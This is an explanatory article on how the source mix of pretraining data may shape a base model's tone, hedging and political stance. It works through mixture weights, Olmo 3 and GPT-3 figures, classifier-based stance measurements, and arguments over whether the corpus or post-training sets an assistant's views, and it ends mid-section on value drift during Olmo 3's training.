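# How the pretraining data mixture changes a base model's tone, hedging and moral stance

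## What a data mixture is, and what tone, hedging and stance mean for a base model

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions or act as an assistant. Its training text comes from sources such as web pages, academic papers, code, encyclopedias, forums and books, and the data mixture is the share of training that each source gets. Developers mostly choose the shares by testing which ones raise scores in mathematics, coding and question answering. But the shares could also affect a model's tone (how it sounds), hedging (how often its output qualifies a claim) and stance (which side its output takes on a moral or political question). Few experiments have tested this directly, and researchers interpret the evidence differently.

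### Training stages

Training text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the token actually found there becomes more probable. For a document of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

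The formula has no term for truth, courtesy or caution. If "possibly" often follows certain phrasings in the training text, the model learns to make it probable after those phrasings. Next-token training teaches hedging only through such patterns.

Developers now usually split training into stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens of selected and often machine-written text, and a third stage uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents. All three stages train the model to predict the next token, and together they produce the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model trains on example answers (supervised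 fine-tuning), then on pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference optimization), and then on its own answers, which a program or another model scores (reinforcement learning).

The distinction between a base model and an assistant is not always sharp. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens are instructions with answers, and roughly another 8% are worked-out reasoning traces, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included to prepare the model for post-training. If Olmo 3's base model and the finished assistant sound alike, this assistant-style text may be part of the reason.

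### Weights and repetitions

Write $w_i$ for the share of training tokens that comes from source $i$. Every token comes from somewhere, so the weights sum to 1. If source $i$ holds $n_i$ tokens and training runs for $T$ tokens, the model passes through that source

$$r_i = \frac{T\,w_i}{n_i}$$

times on average.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is a convenient historical example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) printed its whole mixture. English Wikipedia held about 3 billion tokens and had a weight of 3%, and training ran for 300 billion tokens, which gives 300 × 0.03 ÷ 3 = 3.0 passes over Wikipedia. The printed figure is 3.4, a gap that rounding can explain (the printed weights add up to 101%). Sampling in proportion to size would have given Wikipedia a weight of only 0.6%, so OpenAI upweighted it about fivefold. Brown and colleagues say they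 sampled more often from sources they thought were better, and accepted a little overfitting as a result. The filtered web crawl had a weight of 60%, but training still covered less than half of it.

Olmo 3's pretraining mixture looks quite different. In the table, the pool is the text Ai2 had collected and cleaned. The last column shows the number of tokens in the mix divided by the number in the pool.

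| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Weight | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Preprints with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
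| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Code and mathematics are upweighted here. Wikipedia gets almost exactly its natural share, roughly a seventieth of its weight in GPT-3. Encyclopedic text tends to come later in training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks among the high-quality sources for midtraining, and Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions that Ai2 generated from Wikipedia passages. A source's weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which training stage it applies to.

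Ettinger and colleagues chose their mixture weights by experiment. They trained many very small models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures, measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted a regression to the results to predict the best mixture. They also avoided repeating any type of text more than about four to seven times. Among web pages, the procedure strongly favored those about science and software. They did not consider tone or stance when choosing the weights, so any effect the weights have on either is a by-product.

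Two features of the arithmetic complicate any experiment on dispositions. First, the weights sum to 1, so raising the share of encyclopedic text lowers the share of something else, and a model with more Wikipedia and fewer forums may hedge less because of either change. Second, the number of passes over a source depends on the length of training as well as on the source's weight, so a mixture tuned on a short run can be far from the best one for a longer run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the mixture that gave a 1.17-billion-parameter model the lowest prediction loss on held-out Wikipedia text. Tuning the mixture on a run about one sixteenth as long missed the best web share by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.10 when they shrank the sources along with the run, so that the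 number of passes matched the full run.

Prediction loss is very different from tone, but the same mistake is possible when studying tone. A small model trained briefly on a mixture with 20% encyclopedic text has not had the same treatment as a large model trained at length on the same mixture. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to about four passes over the same text helped as much as fresh text, with diminishing returns after that.

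### Dolma and DCLM

Researchers can't study any of this if the training text is secret, and it usually is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DataComp-LM* that even the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, who publish their models' weights, describe the training data only in outline. Much of the research on mixtures therefore uses two public corpora.

Dolma is Ai2's corpus for the Olmo models. *Dolma* (2024) documents the first version, which had three trillion tokens from the web, academic papers, code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The table gives the composition of the current version, Dolma 3. Its pretraining sources no longer include public-domain books, which makes the effect of books harder to test. Ai2 publishes Dolma 3 both as *Dolma 3 Pool*, which has over nine trillion tokens before any weighting, and as the mix of about six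 trillion tokens that the models trained on.

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) combines a corpus with a test procedure. Its raw pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, all from before 2023. Li and colleagues filtered this pool down to DCLM-Baseline, a training set of 3.8 trillion tokens. They also fixed the model design and training settings at each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so that models at the same scale differ only in their training data. Participants can filter the pool or mix in outside sources such as Wikipedia. The resulting models are scored on 53 tasks, which cover areas like mathematics, textbook knowledge and common sense. These tasks don't measure hedging or stance, so studying either requires separate measurements.

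In both corpora, the label "web pages" covers many registers, or types of writing tied to a situation. The 76% of Dolma 3 that comes from the web includes explainers, product pages, forum threads and opinion columns, so a source's share of the mixture is a poor guide to how much of each register the mixture contains. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and by format, and showed that developers can rebalance a corpus along both. Ai2 used it to sort Dolma 3's web pages into 24 topics but did not use the format categories. Format is closer to register than topic is, so Ai2 did not directly tune the division most likely to matter for tone.

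Researchers who have access to the training text can trace a model's output back to it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) does this for the moral reasoning of OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model. Of the training documents its search tool matched to the model's English answers, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. But pretraining supplies nearly all the text there is to match, and a match does not establish that the document caused the answer.

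*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, published by Ai2, describes a more thorough study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They sampled 5.68 million Dolma 3 documents across 576 categories and estimated how much each had influenced Olmo 3's answers on four benchmarks. Literature, customer support and other interpersonal writing had an unusually strong influence on answers about social situations. When they made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Social reasoning is an ability rather than a disposition, but the result suggests that different kinds of writing affect a model in different ways.

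The cleanest method is to train again on altered data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, varying only the material about AI systems. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which largely explains why such experiments are rare. They are getting cheaper for small models. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released five fully open base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with their data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single eight-GPU machine.

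### Tone, hedging and stance

Everyday words for manner and opinion need some tightening before anyone can count them.

Tone is the manner of a text, as distinct from what it claims. It can be formal or chatty, detached or warm. A crude but usable measure is the number of first- and second-person pronouns per 1,000 words, which is near zero in encyclopedia entries and high in forum posts.

Hedging is the use of words that lower commitment to a claim, such as "may", "possibly" or "it seems". The measure is the number of hedges per 1,000 words, counted from a list fixed in advance. This count also includes the "may" in "visitors may enter", which expresses permission. It does not measure whether a hedge was warranted, so a model that hedges often is not necessarily well calibrated.

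Stance is which side of a moral or political question a model's output favors, and how consistently. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, prefer the word to "bias", which suggests a fault that needs correcting. They score stance from −1 to 1, using 239 statements about eight policy issues from European voting-advice websites. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state. They give the model each statement in 72 wordings, 30 times each, and collect 2,160 answers. If support counts as +1 and opposition as −1, a model that supports a larger welfare state in 80% of its answers scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A score near 0 means that the answers are split about evenly between the two sides.

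Ceron and colleagues score training text on the same scale. Where $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the score is $(S-O)/(S+O)$, so 300 documents for and 100 against give 0.5. The shared scale makes it possible to check whether the two scores rise and fall together.

A base model continues text and has had little or no training in answering questions, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on a worksheet. To measure its opinions, researchers either sample many continuations and classify them, or use a forced choice, in which they compare the probabilities the model gives to prepared answers. Tice and colleagues use forced choice to measure conduct. Each item describes a situation and offers two actions, and the score is how often the model gives the worse one the higher probability. They present every item in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, because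 the order alone can change the result.

### Default voice and register

A change in the mixture can affect these measures by changing which voice the model uses when the prompt doesn't specify one, or by changing how the model writes within a given voice.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that encyclopedic text has 4 hedges per 1,000 words and forum text has 12, that a corpus contains nothing else, and that the model, when given no cue, writes in each register as often as the corpus does. With 5% encyclopedic text, the default rate is

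$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 12 = 11.6.$$

With 20%, it is

$$0.20 \times 4 + 0.80 \times 12 = 10.4.$$

The model now hedges about a tenth less by default, but its encyclopedia entries and forum posts each contain as many hedges as before, so this is a default shift. Suppose instead that the encyclopedic share stays at 5% and some other change in the data makes the model's forum posts more assertive, at about 10.7 hedges per 1,000 words. The default rate is again 10.4, but this is a within-register shift. Unprompted text alone is not enough to distinguish the two shifts. They can be distinguished by counting hedges after a prompt that sets the register, such as the first lines of a forum thread.

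Probability theory gives some idea of when to expect each. A model that had learned the mixture perfectly would treat a prompt $q$ as evidence about the kind of text it came from:

$$P(i \mid q) \propto w_i\, p_i(q),$$

where $p_i(q)$ is the probability of the prompt in source $i$. The weights matter most when the prompt is uninformative. In the invented corpus, take a prompt that is 100 times as likely in encyclopedic text as in forum text. With a 5% weight, the model continues in the encyclopedic register 84% of the time; with 20%, it does so 96% of the time, and the hedging rate falls from 5.3 to 4.3. If the prompt is 10,000 times as likely in encyclopedic text, the rate is 4.0 under either mixture. A strong cue swamps the weights.

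Only default shifts are possible in this ideal model, because in the formula the amount of encyclopedic text has no effect on what forum text looks like. Real models use the same parameters for every register, so training on one can change how the model writes in another. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens and how large the effect is.

The distinction matters for what an assistant inherits from its base model. Tice and colleagues describe a base model as holding a distribution of behaviors, from which it draws when a prompt sets up a particular persona. Post-training fixes one persona, the assistant, which acts as a very strong cue. A shift in the base model's default behavior might disappear after post-training, while a change in how it writes as an assistant could remain.

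### Three views

One view is that the pretraining corpus sets a model's tone, hedging and moral stance, and that the model reproduces opinions and writing styles in the proportions found in its training text. Another view is that these traits come mainly from post-training and that the base model is a "relatively neutral substrate", a phrase Tice and colleagues use for an assumption they dispute. Others argue that the usual tests measure neither influence, because a base model's answers depend too much on how a questionnaire is worded and laid out.

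Researchers disagree on four questions. Can they measure hedging and tone separately from topic and vocabulary? Does adding text that argues for a position change a model's stance? Do developers' usual mixture choices, such as upweighting encyclopedic and educational pages, also change it? Do any such effects persist after post-training?

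## The view that the corpus sets the stance

The argument that the corpus sets the stance starts with its size. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus takes up 22.4 terabytes, while its supervised fine-tuning examples take up 1.4 gigabytes and its preference pairs 1.5 gigabytes. The post-training data also contains a smaller share of political text. Ceron and colleagues ran a classifier over samples of each dataset, and it labeled 5.8% of the pretraining documents as left- or right-leaning, compared with 1.6% of the fine-tuning examples and 2.1% of the preference data. The model is therefore trained on far more text that takes a side on taxes, borders and welfare in pretraining than in post-training.

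The second part of the argument is that the model imitates its corpus. If most documents that take a side on migration oppose tighter limits, a model that predicts those documents well will tend to complete a sentence about migration with the same view. This can happen without anyone at the laboratory intending it or knowing about it.

The corpus view also depends on a third claim, that tendencies learned in pretraining resist change. Post-training comes last and works directly on how the model answers questions, so even a small amount might otherwise overwrite them.

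### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models have a property it calls elasticity, which has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the more thoroughly post-training has changed a model, the faster it returns toward that distribution when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

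Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A compressor gives short codes to probable text, so predicting a dataset well and compressing it well are the same thing. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the best overall result comes from favoring the largest dataset. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller dataset on which someone later fine-tunes the assistant. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. Ji and colleagues derive

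$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

As $D_3$ grows, the model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, but its fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast (the $\Theta$ omits a constant factor). For OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples, $k$ would be about 16,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force pulls on both springs, but the stiff one hardly stretches.

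They also fine-tuned models of several types and sizes. Performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was back near its pretraining distribution. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

The theorem supports the corpus view less than it appears to. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Alignment data comes after pretraining data, and that order could matter a great deal. The theorem also concerns further training of a finished assistant. Without that training, the assistant can keep answering as post-training taught it to. Finally, compression measures fit to a whole dataset, and political stance is a tiny part of that dataset. Elasticity gives a reason to think that pretraining tendencies remain in the model, but it doesn't establish that an assistant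 expresses them.

### The lean of the training text

Ceron and colleagues tested the corpus view more directly by measuring the political leanings of training text and of models on the same issues. The latest version of their paper focuses on Olmo 3, and they found very similar patterns when they repeated the analysis on OLMo 2. For comparison, they included two corpora from other developers, RefinedWeb (filtered web text used to train the Falcon models) and the Pile (an older mixed corpus used to train the Pythia models).

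Researchers sampled about 300,000 pretraining documents and 200,000 midtraining documents from OLMo 2's data and sorted them into left, right and neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.8 to 1 in the pretraining sample and 3.1 to 1 in the midtraining sample. The post-training text was less political but more lopsided, with ratios of 6.3 to 1 in the preference data and 11.8 to 1 in the fine-tuning examples.

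The latest version uses two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, as the classifier. A document counts as left or right if one model gives it that label and the other labels it neutral. If one model labels it left and the other right, Gemma 4's label is used. When Gemma 4 was tested alone on news articles, about 87% of its left and right labels were correct. But it identified only 50% of the left-leaning articles and 68% of the right-leaning ones, which would make a corpus look less left-leaning than it is.

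Errors on neutral text could matter more. Gemma 4 wrongly gave a political label to 9% of the neutral test articles, which is more than the share of OLMo 2's pretraining documents that received any political label. Most web pages are presumably easier to recognize as neutral than news articles, since otherwise more of the pretraining documents would have received a political label. Still, when political documents are this rare, even a low error rate on neutral ones can distort the ratio.

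Ceron and colleagues also found a lean to the left when they counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning, a method that needs no text classifier. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%, so the left's share of the two together was 84.6%. It was 85.9% in RefinedWeb and 79.9% in Dolmino 3, Olmo 3's midtraining mix. However, the list used for the count contains more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. An earlier version of the paper corrected for this and found a much smaller lean to the left, with the left's share at 59% to 65% across OLMo 2's two corpora and RefinedWeb.

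### Stance toward eight policies

A document's leaning reveals little about its position on a particular policy, so Ceron and colleagues used a second classifier to judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. They tested two language models for this task, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 documents from Dolma that two people had labeled. The models had average precision (the share of labels that were right) of 0.77 and 0.78, and average recall (the share of cases found) of 0.88 and 0.84. Precision was lowest for law and order, at 0.69 for both. The test set had only 8 to 28 opposing documents per policy, although these are the cases that matter most.

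The table shows the score from the previous section, $(S-O)/(S+O)$, calculated from the paper's counts of supporting and opposing documents for OLMo 2's data and the two outside corpora.

| Policy | OLMo 2 pretraining | OLMo 2 midtraining | RefinedWeb | The Pile | OLMo 2 fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
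| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.53 |

On every policy, every corpus leans toward the side that Ceron and colleagues class as left. The signs of the figures are more trustworthy than their sizes. The earlier version of the paper used a different classifier, Llama 3.1, and put OLMo 2's pretraining corpus at about 0.78 on the welfare state, compared with 0.53 here. That gap is larger than any difference between pretraining corpora within a row of the table.

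To score the models, Ceron and colleagues used their 2,160 answers to each voting-advice statement. The 72 wordings behind those answers combine 12 sets of instructions with six versions of the statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement of the opposite view. If $A$ answers agree with statement $j$ and $D$ disagree, then $r_j=(A-D)/(A+D)$, and the score for a whole policy is a weighted average,

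$$\text{stance} = \frac{\sum_j |r_j|\,(a_j r_j)}{\sum_j |r_j|},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The weights $|r_j|$ make consistent answers count for more. Suppose two statements both favor a larger welfare state, and a model scores 0.8 on one and −0.1 on the other. A plain average would be 0.35, while the weighted score is (0.64 − 0.01) ÷ 0.9 = 0.70. A model that wavers on most statements can therefore get a fairly strong policy score from the few on which it is consistent.

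In the OLMo 2 experiments, the base models' stances were weak, mainly because their answers changed with the wording, but they nearly always fell on the same side as those of the post-trained models. The one exception was Pythia, which slightly favored a restrictive migration policy. Its training corpus, the Pile, also has the weakest opposition to that policy of any corpus, but RefinedWeb's score is almost the same, and Falcon, which was trained mostly on RefinedWeb, was not an exception.

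Ceron and colleagues then used Pearson's $r$ to compare each model's eight policy scores with those of its training data. Pearson's $r$ is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The average was 0.88. Pythia had the lowest value, 0.66, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

They read this as support for the corpus view but note that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. The base models are the most useful evidence, because if a model leans left before post-training, post-training can't be the only source of the lean. The assistant-style text in midtraining makes this a little less clear.

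### What the correlation leaves open

Eight policies are very few points for a correlation. For a correlation of 0.88, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.98, and for Pythia's 0.66 it gives −0.08 to 0.93. The approximation also assumes that the policies are independent, which they aren't, since people who want more environmental protection often want a larger welfare state too.

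A high $r$ is also easy to get. A hypothetical respondent that took the left's side on all eight policies with equal force, scoring 1 on four and −1 on the other four, would have a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. That is higher than the models' average, even though the respondent's scores use no information from the corpus. So $r$ mostly reflects that the corpus and the model both lean left, and anything that gave a model a uniform left lean would produce a similar figure.

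Pearson's $r$ also doesn't depend on scale. If all of a model's scores shrank to a tenth of their size, the correlation would stay the same. A base model that barely prefers one side can therefore correlate with the corpus as strongly as an assistant that takes that side nearly every time. If post-training turns a weak preference into a strong one, $r$ won't detect the change.

For the question of the data mixture, there is a more serious problem. The four pretraining corpora in the latest version (Dolma 3, Dolmino 3, RefinedWeb and the Pile) correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model $M$ correlates with its own corpus $A$ at $r_{MA}$, and the two corpora correlate at $r_{AB}$, then the model's correlation with the other corpus $B$ must lie within

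$$r_{MA}\,r_{AB} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}.$$

With correlations of 0.88 and 0.96, the model's correlation with a corpus it never saw must be between 0.71 and 0.98. The model therefore has to match that corpus fairly well, and may match it better than its own. The range is narrower for Pythia because the Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997. Pythia's correlation with RefinedWeb must be between 0.60 and 0.72, whatever Pythia learned from the Pile.

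The correlations would point to the mixture only if each model matched its own corpus better than it matched the other model's. Pythia, for example, would have to follow the Pile more closely than it followed Dolma 3, and Olmo 3 would have to do the reverse. Ceron and colleagues don't report this comparison; they correlate each model only with data from its own training. They do the same for the later stages of OLMo 2, where the correlation was 0.93 between the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning examples, compared with 0.88 between the base model and its pretraining corpus. Since all these datasets lean the same way, the small increase is hard to interpret.

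The comparison would have little statistical power anyway. The Williams test checks whether one set of scores correlates more strongly with a second set than with a third. With eight policies, two corpora that correlate at 0.96 and a model that correlates with its own corpus at 0.88, the model's correlation with the other corpus would have to be about 0.76 or lower for the difference to be significant. Using the 239 individual statements instead of the eight policies would increase the power, if someone could find enough documents about each statement.

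The corpus view contains two claims. The first is that web text in general gives models their political lean, and the second is that a developer's choice of sources changes it. Ceron and colleagues' results are evidence for the first claim and, if anything, count against the second, because corpora with different sources and filters had nearly the same political lean.

The corpora do differ in the strength of their stances, though. Dolma 3, which is more heavily curated, differs significantly from the Pile on five of the eight policies and from RefinedWeb on four. Stances toward open foreign policy and liberal economic policy differ in every comparison of Olmo 3's two corpora with the Pile and RefinedWeb, while stances toward law and order and restrictive financial policy differ in none. If the mixture matters, models trained on these corpora should differ most on foreign and economic policy.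 Comparing Olmo, Falcon and Pythia can't isolate the mixture's effect, because the models also differ in design, size and length of training.

In the sample from OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, 1,427 documents supported a larger welfare state and 438 opposed it. Adding 989 opposing documents, about 0.3% of the sample, would bring the score to zero. If models simply copied the balance of opinion in their training text, a developer could neutralize the stance with a change too small to notice in a table of source weights. Doubling the share of a source that rarely discusses welfare would do almost nothing. On this reasoning, the weight of "web pages" or "encyclopedias" matters less than how much argument each contains and which side it supports.

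### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, covered more issues and added a comparison with people. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases from an existing survey in which 1,500 to 2,158 people had said whether they agreed with each ruling. One case asks whether states may ban in-person religious gatherings during a pandemic. They asked eight post-trained models about each case in six question formats, collecting five answers per format. A model's score on a case is the share of its 30 answers that support the court.

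For the training text, they searched five public corpora for keywords from each case and the names of the parties. In Dolma, this gave between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Llama 3 rated how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5, and they averaged these ratings to get the corpus's score. The scores are also noisy, since Llama 3's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.68. But leaving out a random fifth of the documents hardly changed the scores.

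Two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study known to have trained on exactly one of these corpora, correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, both highly significant with 32 cases. Both models also matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey responses of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. This counts against the idea that models and corpora agree only because both reflect American public opinion, and Ceron and colleagues' study has no such evidence.

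But the match isn't specific to a model's own corpus. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, three corpora that also correlate strongly with one another. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. Of the two exceptions, T0 matched C4, the closest public stand-in for its own corpus, better than it matched the other four, but not significantly. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched neither of the two corpora closest to its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the non-English text in that data contains different opinions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

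OLMo's answers showed no significant correlation with its post-training data. This is weak evidence that the answers come from pretraining, because only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning data, and only 10 had any in the preference data.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) also examines C4, a filtered web corpus that Google used for its T5 models, on 15 political topics. To limit classifier bias, the study has a language model rate each document several times, each time in the role of a person with different politics, so that the left and right labels don't depend on a single viewpoint. C4 leaned clearly left on social topics such as abortion and gay rights, and was more balanced on economic ones. Ceron and colleagues found strong left-leaning stances on economic policy in all their corpora, so the two studies agree less on economics than on social questions.

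The link to model behavior is weaker here. According to *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the stances of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) correlated with C4's at 0.56 across the topics (p = 0.03). The correlation for Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) was only 0.40, which is not significant. Meta and Google describe the training data of these model families only in outline, so neither figure compares a model with a corpus it is known to have been trained on. The researchers also fine-tuned models and measured how their answers changed. This evidence is closer to that from experiments that train a model on partisan or state media, because the researchers choose the text and can observe its effect.

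## The view that post-training sets the stance

A base model will probably argue for a higher minimum wage if it is continuing a union newsletter, and against one if it is continuing a small-business column. Both continuations are good predictions, and neither is more the model's own opinion than the other. The case for post-training starts from this lack of a consistent stance. Post-training teaches the model to answer in a single voice, the assistant's, whoever is asking, and this consistency gives the assistant recognizable opinions.

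This view is compatible with the left lean that Ceron and colleagues found in base models, because that lean was weak and post-training could still account for most of what makes a position stable. The disagreement is about how much of an assistant's final position one could predict from its base model.

### Post-training as the choice of a persona

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a detailed account of post-training as selection, an idea they say is not original to them. They compare a language model to an author who can write many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. In their account, post-training "elicits and refines" one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

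The formal version treats post-training as learning from evidence. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example then adds weight to the ones that would have given that answer. If $h$ is a hypothesis about what the Assistant is like, and the examples are questions $x_k$ with answers $y_k$, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

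$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h)\prod_k P(y_k \mid x_k, h).$$

A few consistent post-training examples can outweigh what the pretraining corpus suggested about the Assistant. Suppose a base model gives odds of 1 to 9 that the Assistant takes sides on politics, and each of ten post-training answers is twice as likely if the Assistant takes sides as if it doesn't. After those ten answers, the odds are $2^{10}/9$, or about 114 to 1.

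The corpus still matters in two ways. First, it sets the starting odds. Examples about cooking or code leave those odds at 1 to 9, because both kinds of Assistant would answer them alike. If a developer never trains on political questions, the assistant may therefore keep the base model's lean. Second, the corpus determines which traits go together. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Similarly, if the patient, well-informed writers in the corpus mostly lean left, training on patient, well-informed answers could make an assistant lean left without a single political example. Post-training would then trigger the stance through a link between manner and politics that the model learned in pretraining.

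Some evidence from models' internal activity also suggests selection. Marks and colleagues describe work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in that activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues caution that representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is.

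Their account better supports the claim that post-training selects a persona than the claim that this persona stays consistent. They explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in all contexts, because earlier turns in a conversation can still change which version of the Assistant the model writes.

### Stance after each stage of post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best-controlled evidence for the post-training view, because they tuned the same base models on different data. They ran supervised fine-tuning on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, using either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks and answers. At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers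 to each. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic.

Stances changed early in training and moved toward those most common in the data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase coming in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. When Bhatia and colleagues classified relevant examples from the two datasets, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

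GPT-4o had no category for rambling or off-topic text, which base models often produce, so some of the change from the base model may reflect learning to answer. Comparing the two tuned Llamas avoids this problem because both answer questions. They also share a base model, so only the fine-tuning can explain the 0.37 gap between their neutral shares. But the gap is between neutrality and support, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning data can reverse a position. WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, so the model trained on them partly learned reticence, which overlaps with hedging.

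Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference optimization methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, and concluded that standard preference data changes stances very little. Some of the changes they measured were larger than that. On one popular dataset, SimPO raised support by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change, compared with the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration. Still, the team offers a good reason to expect small effects. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and length, so they contain little information about which side to take.

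To test this explanation, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and weakening the penalty allowed more change. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way. Preference optimization can therefore change a stance substantially, but it works best in the direction fine-tuning has already set.

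Researchers who followed Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant through its training found that preference optimization mattered more. They tested the base model and the model after each later stage: fine-tuning on reasoning examples, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. Their test has 43,960 queries covering 265 values. Each query sets two values against each other without asking about either directly. For each query, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample answers ranging from strongly against to strongly in favor of each value. A judge model used these samples to place Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher placement counted as the one Olmo favored.

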